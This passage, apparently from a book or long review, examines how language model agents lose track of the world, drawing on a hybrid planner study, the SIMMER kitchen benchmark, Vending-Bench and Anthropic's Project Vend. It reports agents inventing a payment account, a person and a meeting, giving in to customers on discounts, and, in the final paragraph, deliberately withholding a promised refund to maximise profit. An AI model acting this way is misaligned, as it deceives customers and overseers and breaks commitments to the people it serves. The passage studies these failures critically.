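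The smaller comparisons are too noisy to explain the collapse. Success hardly changed when the agent had 2 available actions instead of 16, which counts against the idea that larger puzzles simply give it too much to search. Hiding parts of the state cut the success rate from 40 per cent to zero. However, every comparison included the same baseline condition, and the success rate in that condition varied between comparisons (8, 12, 20 or 40 per cent), so only a very large effect would stand out.

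Song and Cai built two other environments, one for navigating between rooms and one for using chains of software tools. Neither produced a clean pattern in early trials, so they ran the main experiment only on the puzzles, following a rule they had fixed in advance. The data therefore support a steep decline for one model in one environment, but they don't establish that language model agents in general have a critical point.

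Song and Cai found that the agent's state description went wrong first and invalid actions followed, so the agent was choosing actions for a state that no longer held. They had predicted that the state description and the actions would deteriorate together.

This supports the idea that faulty tracking causes bad plans, but the experiment's design is partly responsible for tracking errors appearing before bad actions. The agent writes its description of the state after one action and uses it to choose the next, so an error in the description can affect only later actions. A description also contains many facts, while an action depends on a few, so the description has more chances to be wrong. A better test would replace the agent's description with the true state and check whether its actions recover. Song and Cai suggest running the puzzles with an external record of the state but leave this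 to future work.

### How false claims spread

One false claim can make an agent lose track of a whole task. *Grounded Iterative Language Planning* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a six-task workflow in which the agent writes that task 3 is complete, although it is still pending. The agent then tries task 5, which depends on task 3, and the environment rejects the action. The agent adds three more false claims to explain the rejection and runs out of time.

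They measured such errors in four kinds of simulated work: completing workflows, chaining software tools, allocating resources and repairing faults. At every step, the agent chooses an action and writes down which items will change status as a result. The false-state rate is the share of these predictions that are wrong. Propagation depth is the number of later steps that build on a false claim before the agent recovers or the task ends.

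Their hybrid planner checks the language model against a small neural network trained on correct records of the same environment. It works in four stages:

1. The network predicts, for each available action, whether it is valid, what it will change and how risky it is. The program puts a selection of these predictions in the prompt.
2. The language model chooses an action and predicts its effects.
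3. The program compares the two predictions and asks the language model to revise its answer if they disagree too much.
4. If the network rates the chosen action as very risky, the program asks the language model to choose again from safer actions.

The comparison divides the number of items that both the language model and the network predict will change by the number that either predicts will change. A score below 0.3 triggers a revision. If the language model predicts that tasks 3 and 7 will change and the network predicts only task 3, the score is 1/2, so the false claim about task 7 does not trigger a revision. The score also ignores what the items change to. If both predict a change only in task 3, the score is 1 even if one predicts that the task will succeed and the other that it will fail.

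Song and Cai derive how much the check should help. If an error occurs with probability *p*, the program detects it with probability *α* and the revision repairs a detected error with probability *β*, the probability of an error after the check is

*p*(1 − *αβ*).

They estimate *α* at about 0.83 and *β* at about 0.93, which would remove 77 per cent of the errors. The formula assumes that a revision never makes a correct prediction wrong.

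In live tests with GPT-4o-mini, the false-state rate was 17.6 per cent over 80 episodes without the network and 3.5 per cent over 76 episodes with it. The rate fell in all four kinds of work, and the agent used about 20 per cent more tokens with the network. But it completed every task either way, so these tests don't show that false claims harmed its work or that correcting them helped.

False claims may have done little harm because each new prompt included the true current state. An agent that wrongly wrote "task 3 is complete" could read at the next step that the task was pending. Agents that rely on their own notes don't have this protection. The tasks were also short, with at most eight steps.

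The results for longer tasks look much stronger, but they come from a program that imitates a language model agent. In these simulations, the hybrid planner raised overall success from 66.8 to 83.8 per cent and lowered propagation depth from 2.45 to 1.51 steps. On tasks of more than ten steps, success rose from 47 to 76 per cent.

Song and Cai fitted the imitation to five live episodes with GPT-4o-mini. The agent always completed short episodes like these, so they can't be used to estimate how often it would fail on longer tasks. The simulated decline over long tasks therefore depends heavily on the program's assumptions. The live tests are good evidence that a trained network can reduce false predictions in a familiar environment, but the simulated gain in success is closer to a hypothesis.

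The network also needs knowledge of the environment. In another live test, GPT-4o-mini followed links through a database of facts. Without the network, the false-state rate was 89 per cent and the agent completed 10 of 12 tasks. With it, the rate was 80 per cent and the agent completed 9. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the false predictions were about identification codes that no language model could have guessed, and an agent can look up a code even if it predicts the wrong one. Song and Cai think some of the network's corrections disturbed actions that were already right.

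### Failures that produce no error message

The workflow agent at least received a rejection when it tried task 5. A cook who chops salad on a board just used for raw chicken gets no such signal, because every action works and the meal looks fine.

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, call this a latent failure. (This Lu is not the author of *World Models in Pieces*.) They built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, based on recipes from two websites. A language model receives a recipe and writes a complete plan as a sequence of simple actions, such as grabbing a knife or switching on the stove. A program carries out the plan and tracks facts that most simulated homes leave out, including which surfaces raw meat has touched. It reports immediate failures, where an action is impossible, and latent failures, which appear only when it inspects the final state.

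Some latent failures are reversible, such as forgetting the salt, which a cook can add later. But by the time anyone finds out that a salad is contaminated, replanning is useless because the salad can't be made safe again.

Lu and colleagues tested six models on 100 recipes, which needed about 27 actions on average. They also tried a prompt called counterfactual foresight, which instructs the model to predict how each action will change the state, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. The table gives the share of plans with each kind of failure.

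| Model | Any failure | Latent | Irreversible | Latent, with foresight | Irreversible, with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 56% | 24% | 17% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 32% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 29% | 28% | 20% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% | 45% | 43% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 48% | 36% | 35% | 30% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 46% | 34% | 37% | 37% |

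The best model wrote a plan with no failures for only 17 of the 100 recipes. Most plans contained an impossible action, often because the model did not account for the simulated cook's limit of holding one thing at a time. A real robot would detect such an error at once and could correct it.

The most common latent failures involved contamination that spread by contact. Others involved steps that recipes don't mention, or chores after the meal was ready, such as turning off the oven. Lu and colleagues wrote the rules that determine what counts as a failure. One of their examples is cracking a dirty egg without washing it, although British and American food authorities advise against washing shop-bought eggs.

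With GPT-5.4, ReAct's feedback at every step cut the average number of immediate failures per plan from 1.75 to 0.06 but raised latent failures from 1.11 to 1.98. The kitchen program reports impossible actions but not a dirty chopping board, and ReAct, as a form of replanning, can repair only the mistakes the agent can observe. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions an agent takes while correcting its plan give it more chances to contaminate something.

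The foresight prompt worked much better for GPT-5.4, and Lu and colleagues separated its two parts to find out why:

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Track the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking the state did not help with latent failures. If a model's description of the kitchen records where the cutting board is but not what has touched it, updating the description more carefully won't reveal the contamination unless something leads the model to add that detail.

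The model's weights must already have contained some information about cross-contamination, because an instruction to look for hazards halved the latent failures without adding any facts about the kitchen. The plan had left that information out. An agent that can explain why deleting a folder is dangerous and then deletes it fails in the same way. People also overlook useful details that a familiar simplification leaves out, but here a general reminder was often enough.

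The remedy was less reliable for other models. Lu and colleagues' report that it improved every model on every kind of failure is true of the average number of failures per plan, but the share of plans with an irreversible failure rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 and hardly changed for Llama 3.3. Even with foresight, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made at least one mistake in about half of their plans.

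None of these three studies tests separately for agents that treat a possible outcome as impossible. The puzzles and the kitchen have no random events. Some actions in the simulated workflows can fail by chance, but the false-state rate doesn't distinguish ignoring that risk from making any other wrong prediction.

### Agents that run shops

Unexpected events are more common in long trials. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Each task is simple, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens.

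Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, made a profit in most runs. In one run that made no profit, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It then declared that the business had collapsed and was closed, although the simulation doesn't allow closure. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI.

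Three of the four causes appear in this run. The agent began with a false claim about a delivery and didn't revise it when restocking failed. It then treated continued trading as impossible, so it concluded that the fee was theft. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context filled up, which suggests that lost text was not the main problem.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then had an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers for about a month. Anthropic reported that the model told some customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also described a conversation about restocking with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist, and objected when a real employee corrected it.

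The next day, the agent promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes. The agent's notes then recorded a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff supposedly told it that somebody had altered it as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but the agent went back to normal work afterwards. Anthropic could not fully explain how the episode started or why the agent recovered.

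The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer Claude models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a second agent as manager. The shop made fewer losses. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions months later at a price fixed in advance, and both agents favoured it until someone told them about a 1958 American law against trading onion futures. The agents had missed a legal obstacle that few human shopkeepers would have thought of either.

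Real customers bargain, make odd requests and try to trick the agent, which exposes failures that a designer might not think to test for. *SIMMER*, by contrast, can detect only the hazards written into its kitchen. A month of trading with real customers also gives a small error time to affect many later decisions.

But the shop had no comparison group, and Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures between the two phases, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The first phase also had only one shop, and another month with the same agent might have gone differently. The incidents a company chooses to describe are likely to be the strangest, so they are poor evidence of how often agents fail.

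### When the world model may not be at fault

An agent can also make a bad decision even when its picture of the world is accurate. In the first phase of Project Vend, an employee questioned whether it made sense to offer staff a discount when almost all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

The agent may have lost the decision from its notes or failed to predict how much money the discounts would lose. Anthropic suspected that training it to be helpful had also made it too willing to please whoever was asking. If so, a better forecast of its profits might have made little difference.

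The same doubt applies to some of the kitchen failures. A model that leaves the oven on may have dropped the oven from its description of the state, in which case adding the oven to its world model would fix the problem. Or it may have treated the finished dish as the end of its job because the recipe didn't include cleaning up, in which case the fix would be to change the goal.

The agent's goal explains one later case better than a faulty world model does. In early 2026, Andon Labs reported on Claude Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench 2, a harder version of the simulation in which the agent was instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its final bank balance. The agent promised a customer a refund and never sent it. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that it had not paid and decided to keep the money because every dollar counted.
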